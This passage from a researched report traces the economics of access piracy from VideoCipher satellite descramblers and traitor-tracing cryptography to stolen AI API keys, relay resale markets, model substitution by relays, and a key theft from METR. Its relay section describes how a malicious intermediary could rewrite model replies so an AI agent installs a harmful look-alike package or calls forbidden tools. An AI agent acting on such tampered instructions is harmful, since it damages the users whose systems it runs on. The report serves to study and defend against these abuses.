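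A later version, VideoCipher RS (for "renewable security"), had a slot for a small card that would let a subscriber's box accept a different signal. The 1988 plan required viewers to have a card from the start. In the version announced in 1992, General Instrument would send cards to legitimate subscribers only if pirates defeated the system, although Robichaux wrote in 1994 as if RS cards were already in use.

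The card was meant to make the next replacement cheap. If a card cost $20 to make and post, for example, 250,000 of them would cost $5 million, a tenth of what General Instrument was about to spend on new boxes. Pirates would also have less reason to invest in breaking a system that the company could afford to change again. But the card would still be in the customer's home, where someone could take it apart.

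### The free exchange of 1992

General Instrument's VideoCipher division announced the exchange together with some of the leading programming services. According to *New Signal Descrambler Aims to Foil Satellite-Dish ‘Pirates’* (Los Angeles Times, 1992), the division would spend more than $50 million on about 250,000 free descramblers, or roughly $200 each. Michael Meltzer, its vice president for sales and marketing, said the signal would change the following autumn, once all legitimate users had their new boxes. Altered boxes would then stop working.

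According to the announcement, 600,000 Americans had altered descramblers, as did an unknown number of people abroad. The American figure is 50% to 71% higher than the trade association's estimate for 1988, despite the countermeasures and the heavier penalties that Congress had set for 1989. Both estimates came from the industry and neither had a published method, so the size of the increase is doubtful, but they give no sign that piracy had fallen.

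The company hoped to recover its money from the pirates, who would have to buy a new box and a subscription. Meltzer expected the box to sell for $399 to $500.

| Share of the 600,000 who buy | Boxes sold | Sales at $399 | Sales at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120,000 | $48 million | $60 million |
| 50% | 300,000 | $120 million | $150 million |
| 100% | 600,000 | $239 million | $300 million |

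On these figures, revenue from sales to about a fifth of the pirates would match the $50 million cost, before subtracting the cost of the boxes sold. If each box cost $200 to make and deliver, as the free exchange suggests, General Instrument would earn at most $199 to $300 per sale and need 167,000 to 251,000 buyers to break even, or 28% to 42% of the estimated pirates. The true number was probably higher, because shops would keep part of the retail price and the company had licensed its technology to 22 competitors.

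Piracy affected General Instrument differently from the channels. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that the company ran its authorisation centre on a nonprofit basis to make money on hardware. Every altered box had started as a genuine one, so General Instrument or a licensee had usually been paid for it. Some people may even have bought descramblers only because they could get them altered. The channels lost subscription fees for as long as an altered box stayed in use.

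The manufacturer therefore had less to gain from an early replacement than the channels did, and would have to pay for it. By 1992 it could also expect to sell new descramblers to many of the people who had modified their old ones.

None of this is evidence that General Instrument delayed on purpose. The cost of replacing every legitimate customer's box is enough to explain a delay, and the company had been paying investigators to pursue dealers since at least 1988. It also had to protect what the Los Angeles Times (1987) had described as a "virtual monopoly" on satellite scrambling, which it could have lost if the channels had given up on its technology or the government had imposed a standard.

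### Conversions after the switch

Wikipedia's older text says that VideoCipher II Plus became standard in 1992 and that all VideoCipher II programming ended in 1993. The 1993 date is too early for at least some channels. On 11 April 1994 the trade paper *Electronic Media* reported that the main pay channels, including HBO, Cinemax, Showtime and Playboy, were in the second stage of moving from VideoCipher II to the renewable system. Hawk, in *Tech*, quoted the report to the Cypherpunks list that month. Robichaux replied that all of these channels were already using VideoCipher II Plus. The two accounts may differ partly because the renewable system was a version of VideoCipher II Plus and people used the names loosely.

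According to the passage Hawk quoted, 30,000 to 40,000 customers a month were converting to authorised equipment. The message gives the period as "for the past for months", apparently a typing error for four months, which would mean 120,000 to 160,000 conversions. At that rate, 600,000 people would take 15 to 20 months to convert. If each converting customer bought a box at the prices Meltzer had expected, monthly sales would be $12 million to $20 million, and four months of sales would roughly cover the cost of the free exchange.

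*Electronic Media* presented the conversions as pirates "finally getting the message". Robichaux thought they were partly a matter of necessity, because older descramblers stopped working as channels ended the data streams they relied on. Honest customers with old equipment would also have had to convert, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of pirates who did. Still, it is at least twice the growth in homes with descramblers reported in 1989. Ending the old data streams appears to have moved many more people to authorised equipment than the earlier countermeasures had, although the number is uncertain because the evidence is a second-hand quotation from one trade report.

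Robichaux also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet "broken" VideoCipher II Plus. He added that "wizard codes", or master keys, were still in use, but did not count this as a break. The remark directly follows a sentence about VideoCipher II Plus, so he probably meant that master keys were circulating for the newer system, but he could have meant the old one. If he meant the newer system, the replacement had stopped the old clones and Three Musketeers chips without ending the supply of keys. This is one person's comment on a mailing list, and it does not show how many people were using the keys.

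Other satellite companies also wanted security they could change later. Primestar, which broadcast to smaller dishes, was preparing to replace its analogue encryption with DigiCipher, General Instrument's digital system, from the following January. In the report that Hawk quoted, the company emphasised that it could change the security as it went along.

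## What cryptographic theory says about shared keys

By the early 1990s, cryptographers were studying how to broadcast a secret to a chosen group of people. A cipher such as DES only keeps out people who do not have the key. A subscriber's descrambler must hold a key to work, and a copy of that key decrypts the broadcast equally well, so a stronger cipher would not have stopped people from using cloned descramblers.

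### What an authorised holder can pass on

An authorised viewer can pass on the long-lived secret in the device, the short-lived key that unscrambles the current part of a programme, or the unscrambled programme itself.

The device secret is the most useful to a pirate because it keeps working without further help, but it also identifies the unit it came from.

The short-lived key does not identify anyone, but the supplier has to keep sending new ones, as the key-delivery services did. This can take very little data. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes VideoCrypt, a system that the British broadcaster BSkyB used, in which a smart card calculated a 60-bit "control word" every 2.5 seconds. All cards on a channel calculated the same control word, so an hour of television depended on 1,440 control words, or less than 11 kilobytes. Kuhn reported that card owners commonly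 published a programme's control words on the web for people who had recorded the scrambled broadcast.

The unscrambled programme contains no key. *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Naor and Pinkas, leaves it unprotected for economic reasons. A pirate television station is expensive and risky to run, and someone who copies an online database has to keep the copy up to date. Keys are easier to sell because they are much shorter than the content they unlock.

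### Broadcast encryption

Suppose a broadcaster wants to send a message that only a chosen group of subscribers can read, and the group keeps changing. It could encrypt the message separately for each member, but the transmission would be very long. It could instead create a key for every possible group and give each subscriber the keys for every group that includes them, but with only 30 subscribers, each would need more than 500 million keys.

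In *Broadcast Encryption*, Fiat and Naor found a compromise by protecting against only a limited number of colluders. They call a scheme *k*-resilient if no *k* people outside the chosen group can learn the message, even by pooling all their keys.

Fiat and Naor's simplest scheme is 1-resilient, meaning that it is secure against one person acting alone. For each subscriber *i*, the broadcaster creates a key *Kᵢ* and gives it to everyone except subscriber *i*. To exclude subscribers 2 and 5, it encrypts the message with the exclusive-or of *K₂* and *K₅*. Everyone else has both keys, while subscriber 2 lacks *K₂* and subscriber 5 lacks *K₅*. But if those two subscribers pool their keys, they can read the message. Each box also needs nearly as many keys as there are subscribers, although Fiat and Naor show how to generate them from about 20 keys for a million subscribers.

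To resist larger coalitions, the broadcaster randomly divides the subscribers into small groups, and does this several times. It then splits the message into one piece per division and uses the simple scheme to send each piece to every group in that division. Reading the message requires all the pieces. There are enough divisions that in at least one of them, no two colluders are in the same group. Pooling keys does not help them in that division, so they miss its piece.

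Fiat and Naor give an example with one billion subscribers, in which a pirate who obtains boxes at random should need about 100,000 of them to break the scheme. Each box stores fewer than 20 keys, and a change of authorisation requires about two million encrypted keys instead of one billion. The subscribers also have to learn who is authorised, which takes another billion bits. To make this manageable, Fiat and Naor suggest separate groups of 1,000 subscribers, which makes the transmission 50 times longer but still only a tenth of the length of individual messages.

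The figure of 100,000 is for pirates who cannot choose whose boxes they get. Fiat and Naor point out that a pirate could advertise for dishonest subscribers who meet certain criteria. A scheme is safe against such a pirate only if it resists every possible coalition of a given size, which requires a longer transmission.

Broadcast encryption lets an operator revoke one unit without sending a separate message to every other unit. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001) later described schemes that can revoke any number of users and do not require receivers to update their stored keys between broadcasts, which would suit a descrambler that had been unplugged for a month. With a million users, each receiver would store about 20 or 200 keys, depending on the scheme. With any of these methods, the operator still has to know which unit to revoke.

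### Traitor tracing

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) addressed that problem, with pay television as a main application. In a traitor tracing scheme, the provider distributes keys in a way that lets it trace the source of the keys in a pirate decoder. If pirates built the decoder from the keys of at most *k* subscribers, the provider can identify at least one of those subscribers with high probability. It cannot guarantee finding more than one, because all the keys may have come from the same person.

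Giving every subscriber a separate key would make tracing easy, but the broadcaster would again need a separate message for each subscriber. Tracing schemes instead give each subscriber a different combination of keys from a common pool. In the simplest version by Naor and Pinkas, the pool is a table with 4*k* keys in each row. Each subscriber receives one randomly chosen key from every row, and nobody else knows which ones.

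The broadcaster divides a programme into blocks, each perhaps a minute long, and encrypts each block with a new key. For each block, it picks a row of keys at random and sends the block key encrypted under every key in that row. Each subscriber can decrypt one of these copies. A pirate decoder needs keys from most of the rows to work reliably.

When the provider obtains a pirate decoder, it can find out which keys are inside by testing how the decoder responds, without opening it. For each key it finds, the provider gives one mark to every subscriber who holds that key, and the subscriber with the most marks is the suspect. If the decoder contains 1,000 keys from ten traitors, at least one traitor must have supplied 100 or more. An innocent subscriber has a one-in-40 chance of holding each key, so would get about 25 marks on average. By the paper's bound, the chance that a particular innocent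 subscriber reaches 100 is at most 2⁻⁷⁵.

Naor and Pinkas compare the overhead for a system with a million subscribers, up to 1,000 traitors and a roughly one-in-1,000 chance of false identification. The first row below follows from their description of separate keys.

| Method | Keys stored by each subscriber | Encrypted keys sent with each block |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each subscriber | 1 | 1,000,000 |
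| Best scheme that traces any useful decoder | 496 | 21,270,000 |
| Threshold scheme with the shortest broadcast | 53,000 | 4,000 |
| Threshold scheme with fewer stored keys | 10,000 | 64,500 |

At this size, the scheme that traces any useful decoder needs a broadcast 21 times longer than using separate keys would. It shortens the broadcast only when there are far more subscribers per potential traitor. The threshold schemes are more efficient because they trace only decoders that can open more than three-quarters of the blocks. Naor and Pinkas argue that this is enough for television, since few customers would pay for a decoder that failed for one minute in every ten.

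Tracing works well with revocation. The provider identifies a traitor, excludes that subscriber's keys and tests the pirate decoder again, repeating this until the decoder no longer works. Naor and Naor call this "trace and revoke" in *Protecting Cryptographic Keys*. Naor and Pinkas credit the cryptographer Birgit Pfitzmann with the objection that a dishonest provider could build a decoder from an innocent customer's keys and accuse that customer of piracy. They reply that providers of many other services could do something similar, and that there is little evidence of it.

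Traitor tracing would have added little against simple VideoCipher II clones, which already carried the identity of the decoder they were copied from. It would have been more useful against key-delivery services, which could sell VideoCipher II's shared keys without revealing where they got them. In a tracing scheme, the only key that everyone shares lasts for one block of the broadcast. A key-delivery service would have to send a new key for every block or hand over personal keys that the provider could trace.

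A customer with a fast connection could still receive a new key for every block. Tassa's *Low Bandwidth Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes* discusses a defence against subscribers who publish short-lived keys over a network. The provider watches which keys appear there and changes how it allocates keys until it has identified and disconnected all the traitors, or they stop publishing keys. The provider must transmit extra data and be able to observe the pirate network.

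### Kuhn's example

Kuhn proposed a similar arrangement that would let an operator recover after pirates had opened some smart cards. In Kuhn's example, the operator creates 300 keys in *L* = 10 groups of *K* = 30, and each card holds one key from each group. The University of Cambridge's *1997 seminars* (1997) lists a talk by Kuhn on attacks on pay television in December 1997.

The operator can send a new session key to every card by encrypting it under each of the 30 keys in a single group. If pirates open some cards, the operator stops using the keys in those cards and encrypts the session key under each of the others. A genuine card still works if it holds at least one key the pirates lack. The operator must replace only the cards for which the pirates have all ten keys.

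Suppose pirates have opened *C* = 20 cards, and that the keys on each card were random. For any one genuine card, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In a given group, the chance that one opened card holds a different key from the genuine card is 1 − 1/*K* = 29/30.
2. The chance that all 20 opened cards hold different keys from it is (29/30)²⁰, or about 0.508. The pirates therefore know the genuine card's key in that group with probability 0.492.
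3. The chance that they know its keys in all ten groups is 0.492¹⁰, or about 0.0008.

The share of genuine cards to replace is therefore (1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*C*)^*L*, or about 0.08%. For a million cards, that is around 840. General Instrument expected to give away about 250,000 descramblers in its exchange, and the same share of that number is about 210.

The result depends heavily on how many cards the pirates open:

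| Cards opened | Share of genuine cards to replace |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004% |
| 20 | 0.08% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 71% |

Once 100 cards have been opened, the operator would have to replace most of the cards anyway. It must also obtain and study the pirates' devices to learn which keys they have. The scheme does not stop an authorised viewer from passing on the session key, the control words or the programme. Publishing the control words, which is Kuhn's own example, would work just as well with these cards.

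Still, the scheme does not depend on any chip keeping its secrets forever. Kuhn expected pirates to reverse-engineer every security chip within weeks if they saw a chance to make a million dollars, and he considered the smart cards of the time unsuitable for a secret shared by the whole system. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn also warned against trusting tamper-resistant hardware, since attackers routinely broke smart cards. Kuhn advised planning for recovery when designing the system. VideoCipher II's spare device keys were of little use against someone who could copy the whole chip.

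### Keys checked on a server

A broadcaster needs complicated key assignments because it sends one signal to everyone and receives nothing back. An AI provider exchanges messages with each customer separately, so it can give every account its own API key without making anyone else's messages longer. It can cancel one key without replacing other customers' keys or equipment.

A pirate decoder could contain a mixture of keys from several subscribers, so tracing the keys to those subscribers requires statistics. But nobody can combine two API keys into a third that works, so each request in the provider's log points to one account.

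The provider still cannot tell from the log who is using that account. Unusual hours or locations may suggest a leak, but a software company may legitimately serve thousands of people through one key. Canceling keys at the first sign of unusual use will cut off some honest customers, while waiting for stronger evidence will let some thieves use the service for longer.

The economic argument for ignoring unscrambled content is also weaker for AI. Naor and Pinkas assumed that a pirate would have to run a broadcasting station or maintain a copy of a whole database. A relay, which passes customers' requests to an AI provider through other accounts, only has to forward each question and return the answer. Its customers never see the key, and the provider sees only the relay's account.

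Limits on the number of colluders are also harder to justify for AI accounts. Naor and Pinkas expected registration and physical identification to make it hard for pirates to collect many personal keys. If AI accounts are easy to open or steal, a relay can replace the ones it loses. For example, a relay that obtains 20 accounts a day and keeps each for three days has about 60 working at any time, even though the provider eventually cancels every one. The provider can reduce that number by detecting misuse sooner or by making new accounts harder to obtain.

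Naor and Pinkas describe a proposal by Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor to put sensitive information, such as the customer's credit card number, into the decryption key so that customers would not want to share the key. Billing similarly discourages some sharing of API keys, because the owner pays for other people's use. It does not deter a thief, or an owner who resells access for more than the provider charges.

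### Marks in copies of a model

A developer cannot revoke copied model weights, because they work without new keys. In this respect, weights are more like an unscrambled programme than a key. The developer can only try to trace a copy to its source, which requires each authorised copy to be different.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, train a model to give particular answers to secret test questions. The questions look ordinary, and the answers are sensible but unusual. To choose an answer, the researchers skip the most likely next words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 1.4%. The owner can later test a suspicious service with these questions without seeing its weights.

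The researchers put 24,576 of these marks, which they call fingerprints, into an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. After further training on ordinary instructions, about 77% of the fingerprints survived when the model began with 1,024, and more than 60% survived when it began with 8,192.

Matching fingerprints are still strong evidence when some are missing. Nasery and colleagues show that, with *M* fingerprints and answers chosen from *k* candidates, the chance of more than *m* matches in an unrelated model is at most exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)²/*M*). If the owner tests 100 fingerprints with *k* = 3 and makes an accusation only when more than 60 match, the chance of falsely accusing an unrelated model is less than one in a million. This assumes that the random choices used to select the answers have stayed secret.

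To make each copy identifiable, the owner gives it a random selection of fingerprints. When a suspicious model gives the planned answer for a fingerprint, every copy with that fingerprint gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. Traitor tracing marks subscribers in much the same way. The researchers simulated 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, giving each fingerprint to each copy with probability 0.243. If nobody colludes and no fingerprints are lost, a leaked copy should score about 498 points and any other copy about 121.

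Three holders who pool their copies can hide many of the differences, but the method still identified at least one of them almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 in each copy. The mathematical guarantee also covers only one member of the coalition, and it assumes that when all the colluders' copies would give the same answer, the colluders give that answer too.

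The number of fingerprints the guarantee requires grows slowly with the number of copies but very quickly with the number of colluders. Going from three colluders to five multiplies the main term in the bound by about 770. Nasery and colleagues consider large coalitions unlikely because running several models for every request is expensive. They leave collusion combined with further training to future work, so the nearly perfect detection rate does not apply to a leaked model that someone has also retrained.

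*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that existing fingerprints of this kind often become undetectable after common changes to a model, and proposes a more robust alternative. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several participants train a model together and each receives a copy. It reports that embedding a different mark in each copy was not enough to trace participants who colluded, and that training that anticipated collusion worked better.

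The owner also needs the right kind of access to the suspicious model. *EverTracer* (2025) detects whether a model has memorised particular training data, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which a thief's service may not provide. *SetPrint* (2026) requires no special training and compares how two models respond to the same altered questions. This can help show that a service is running a certain model, but it cannot distinguish between identical authorised copies. If a thief uses the weights only in private, the owner has no service to test.

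## Observations of markets that resell AI access

In May 2024, researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the account owners' expense. The researchers called this LLMjacking, by analogy with cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig later wrote that in the early attacks, the thieves took credentials from a compromised system and then checked which AI services they could access with them.

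Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reported that some thieves of AI access wanted free use for themselves, while others sold it to people whom AI providers had banned or to customers in sanctioned countries. Attackers also tried to switch on models that the account's owner had not enabled. Sysdig put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day, nearly three times its earlier estimate.

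Besides estimating what a thief could spend, Sysdig counted attackers' requests to Amazon's service for hosted models over several months. The copy of its report in the AI Incident Database gives a total of more than 85,000. About 61,000 of them came in three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July, together roughly 89% of the total. Most days had only hundreds. The count shows how quickly a thief can run up charges, but not how many of the requests came from a reseller's customers.

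### Stolen keys and unlimited plans

By 2026, companies were receiving bills as large as Sysdig had feared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on cases that Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, handled during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the main figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. A company can end up supplying this market without being an AI customer itself. In several incidents, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, the victim had never activated the AI services that the thieves used.

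Google's investigators found that some groups steal credentials, while others run gateways that pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Google calls these gateways "LLM Mixers". David (2026) explains in *LLMjacking* that their operators also meter each customer's use and hide where the requests come from.

One of these services charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250, a discount of 40% to 76%.

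Victims' losses are a poor guide to what resellers earn, which may be far less. A victim can lose $100,000 in a day, equal to about 1,667 monthly fees of $60. The victim pays the full price for all the text the models process, while the reseller's customers pay a flat fee and have no reason to limit their use.

Request counts are not much better as a guide to losses. One thief who supplied the $60 service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and Markovic puts the victim's bill at nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that relays can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or about one cent a call. The length of the requests and the price of the models could explain the difference, and nobody can convert a number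 of calls into a loss without knowing both.

Google believes that the service can make a profit at $60 only by using stolen keys. The price alone does not prove this, because a seller could share one legitimate $250 subscription among five customers, collect $300 and keep $50, provided that their combined use stayed within the plan's limits. The fact that a thief fed keys into the service is much stronger evidence. The service has also announced several outages, which Markovic thinks probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

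Unit 42's cases support the link between theft and resale. In some of them, attackers found credentials that a company had accidentally exposed and connected them to a relay within minutes, which suggests that the relay was already running and needed only another key. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the company stopped the misuse.

Both teams see the companies that call for help, which are likely to be those with the largest bills. Their cases show that stolen keys reach resellers and that the losses can be severe, but not how often this happens. Both teams also have a commercial interest in the threat. Mandiant charges for incident response, and Unit 42 ends its account with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. That interest is a stronger reason to doubt their general statements about a growing threat than to doubt the amounts on particular bills.

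### Pillar's decoys

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoys that looked like AI servers left open to the internet and recorded who connected. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. That average fits a period of 36 days, but Cohen and Fogel say in their full report that the study lasted 40 days, which would make the average 875.

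Only part of this traffic was related to resale. The sessions came from several groups, and by late January a separate campaign to find servers that connect AI models to a company's files, databases and other internal systems accounted for 60% of them. Decoys also attract automated programs that test every address they can find, so one operator with a fast scanner can produce thousands of sessions without stealing anything.

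The evidence for resale concerns one commercial service, which offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official prices. Computers tied to that service tested the decoys, usually two to eight hours after scanners had found them. Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain in which one party scans the internet, another tests what the scanner finds, and a marketplace sells the access. The link between the scanner and the marketplace is the weakest part of this account because it rests on timing. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the reseller may have been reading public scan results.

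Pillar's study is good evidence that at least one reseller looks for unprotected systems as well as stolen keys. It cannot show how large the trade is, because attempts to use a decoy don't measure sales.

### The relay market

Some relays advertise openly. Matt Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) describes a mature consumer market with price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. One directory of relays holds a daily lottery for API keys and publishes the list of entries before each draw so that anyone can check that the result is fair.

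Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised the investigation in July, concluded that the market is mostly Chinese. This fits the providers' regional restrictions, which exclude mainland China. Lenhard found that customers wanted cheap use, a way around those restrictions, or material for distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracked drew a combined 3.6 million website visits a month. This shows substantial interest, but visits don't measure the number of customers, because one person may visit many times to compare prices and a program that uses a relay all day may never load its website.

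Lenhard cites a package with the equivalent of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit, priced at 425 yuan. The buyer pays about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of credit, which Lenhard misstates as about $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the package costs about $60, a discount of 98%.

This discount is far deeper than the 40% to 60% in Pillar's study, but the credit may be worth less than its face value. Unit 42 notes that relays sell their own credits, so the seller decides how quickly a customer uses them up and which model answers.

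Other measures of the market are harder to interpret. Google found that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine, a technology news site. Demand may have grown, or providers may have made accounts harder to obtain. Truesec, a security company, cites research that found almost 33,000 internet addresses with software for distributing and reselling AI quotas, and calls this one of the largest "operations" discovered so far. But many unrelated people can install the same program, and Willison describes the software that relays commonly use as legitimate. A company might run it to share one account among its employees. The number of addresses therefore can't be taken as a count of illegal resellers or as evidence that they belong to a single group.

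### Where relays get their access

Lenhard describes several ways to obtain cheap access without stealing anyone's key. Some operators open accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit. Some pay with stolen cards, or pay with their own and later ask the bank to reverse the charge. Others use prepaid cards with a fixed limit, presumably so that the provider cannot collect more than the card holds. A relay can also send its customers' questions to a company's customer-support chatbot, if the chatbot answers questions unrelated to the company.

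*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes resellers of unused quotas and brokers who create false identities for opening accounts. It separates crimes such as card theft from conduct that only breaks a provider's terms of service. Someone who sells the unused part of a subscription has paid for it, even if the provider forbids resale.

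| Source of cheap access | Who bears the cost | Evidence that relays use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and cloud credentials | The organisation that owns the account | Incident cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group and Unit 42 |
| Unprotected AI servers and chatbots | Their owners | Attempts on decoys seen by Cohen and Fogel, and market research by Lenhard |
| Free trials opened in bulk | The AI provider | Market research by Lenhard |
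| Stolen cards and reversed payments | The provider, the bank or the cardholder | Market research by Lenhard |
| Shared subscriptions and unused quotas | The provider, if customers use more than the flat fee was meant to cover | *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* |

These sources need different defences. A company can protect its own keys, but only the AI provider can limit free trials or check new customers' identities. Lenhard expects stricter identity checks at Anthropic and other providers to push abuse towards companies that build products on their models, since those companies' chatbots and trial accounts give access to the same models.

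### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A relay can also offer low prices by giving customers a cheaper model than the one they ordered. Suppose it sells an expensive model at half the official price but answers with a model that costs a tenth of the official price. It keeps the difference, 40% of the official price, without stealing anything from the provider.

Academic researchers have tested for this by buying access and comparing the answers with those from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) began with papers from two 2024 research conferences. Of 92 projects that used AI models through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers searched public code for the same resellers, then for others that appeared alongside them, and found 17 services in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals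 who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They sent prepared questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and reseller failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical examination questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

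The fingerprint test is probabilistic, so failing it does not prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the answers match a specific other model, and they do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. *Dark Token Economy*, by the threat-monitoring company SOCRadar, is less careful and states that relays swap models "in nearly half of calls". That figure closely resembles the 45.83%, which is a share of 24 combinations at three services. If that is the source, SOCRadar has misrepresented it as a share of all calls in the market.

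A larger and more recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), found mixed results. Wu, Zhao and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's share of correct answers with the official version's. They flagged a relay if the gap was statistically significant, or if it was large but the statistical evidence was somewhat weaker.

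The researchers flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive but not conclusive. Some relays scored far below the official service. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service, and did almost as badly in a second round. Another was flagged for a gap of less than six percentage points, which disappeared when they tested it again.

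The second round took place 11 to 18 days after the first and covered 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven of the combinations gained or lost a flag, and six services were flagged both times. A single test is therefore a weak basis for trusting or accusing a relay.

The test can also miss substitution. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that secretly sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative. The test caught this in only 4% of simulations, compared with 78% when the relay sent half its requests to Luna. The test could also flag a relay that runs the right model, for instance because the relay adds its own instructions to each request or changes the model's settings.

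Wu and colleagues also found billing problems. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Tokens are the small pieces of text that providers charge for. At one of these relays, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether the relay had added hidden text to the request or simply reported a higher number.

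Extra tokens can cancel out a discount. Suppose a relay charges half the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to every request. For a request with 1,000 input tokens, the customer pays for 5,200 at half price, or 2.6 times the official cost of the input. The relay is cheaper only for requests longer than 4,200 tokens. If it added 60,000 tokens, that threshold would rise to 60,000.

The sample leaves out much of the market that Lenhard described. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, required a deposit of no more than $15 and served customers in the United States. They also aimed to recruit about ten relays for the group that charged the official price or more, so the even split does not measure how common low prices are.

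### What relays can do with prompts

A relay can read everything its customers send because it decrypts each request before passing it on, even though its connections to the customer and the AI provider are both encrypted. It can copy a company's source code or private documents, and it can change the answer before the customer sees it.

Altered replies are especially dangerous to a customer using an AI agent, a program that acts on what the model returns. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a malicious relay could change an instruction to install software so that the agent installs a harmful package with a similar name. It also cites a measurement study that documented real abuse by such intermediaries.

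Wu and colleagues checked 3,332 responses to requests about code and software installation for malicious additions and confirmed none. If the responses were independent, the true rate for such requests is less than about one in 1,100 with 95% confidence. However, the requests were harmless and stood alone, so the test would have missed a relay that attacked only long conversations or requests containing passwords. In the first round, four relays returned instructions for the agent to use a tool even though the researchers had forbidden tool use. None did so in the second round.

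Prompt storage is much harder to detect. A relay can keep every conversation and still return perfect answers, so Wu and colleagues did not test for it. SOCRadar states that relay operators log every prompt and response, and Unit 42 warns that they may search customers' sessions for sensitive data. Operators certainly have the opportunity, and prompts have some value to anyone who wants to train a model or steal passwords. But tests of relays' answers cannot show how many operators store prompts, so SOCRadar's claim that they log every prompt and response is not established.

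### The unmeasured share of theft

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much of the resale trade depends on stolen keys. Unit 42 reasons that an operator cannot profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, and that "many operators" therefore use stolen credentials, but it gives no number. Willison, summarising Lenhard's research, puts free trials and unprotected chatbots first among the sources of access and says that resellers "sometimes" use stolen cards or reverse their payments.

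The two accounts differ partly because they draw on different samples, neither of which is representative. An incident-response team encounters a relay when someone has stolen a client's key, so every relay it investigates is likely to be connected to theft. Lenhard studied sellers and their customers, who have little reason to discuss stolen corporate keys in public.

Low prices are not enough to establish how a relay gets its access, because free trials, payment fraud, shared subscriptions and the use of cheaper models can all produce them. Some relays also do not need cheap access. Half of those in the audit by Wu and colleagues charged at least the official price, and could make money by offering several models through one account or by accepting payment methods that the AI providers do not.

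An AI provider could measure part of the trade by buying access from a sample of relays, sending a distinctive request through each one and finding that request in its own logs. The account that sent it would often have a revealing history, such as years of ordinary use by a company followed by a sudden surge, or a free trial opened the day before. Outside researchers cannot do this because the relay hides the account from them. Even the provider would miss any request that a relay had answered with another company's model.

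## Incident reports of stolen and misused AI credentials

Several victims and providers have described individual thefts of AI access in detail. A case report can show that a particular route to a model exists and why the theft went unnoticed, but not how often thieves use that route.

### The theft from METR

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR (2026) published its account on 31 August.

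The key belonged to METR's account for publicly available models. A METR researcher was using it for AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. AI had written much of the application's code, and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to anyone for several days. An attacker obtained the key from one of the agents and kept a way back into the server. METR suspects that the attacker was searching new websites for exposed AI keys, in which case METR was probably not targeted specifically.

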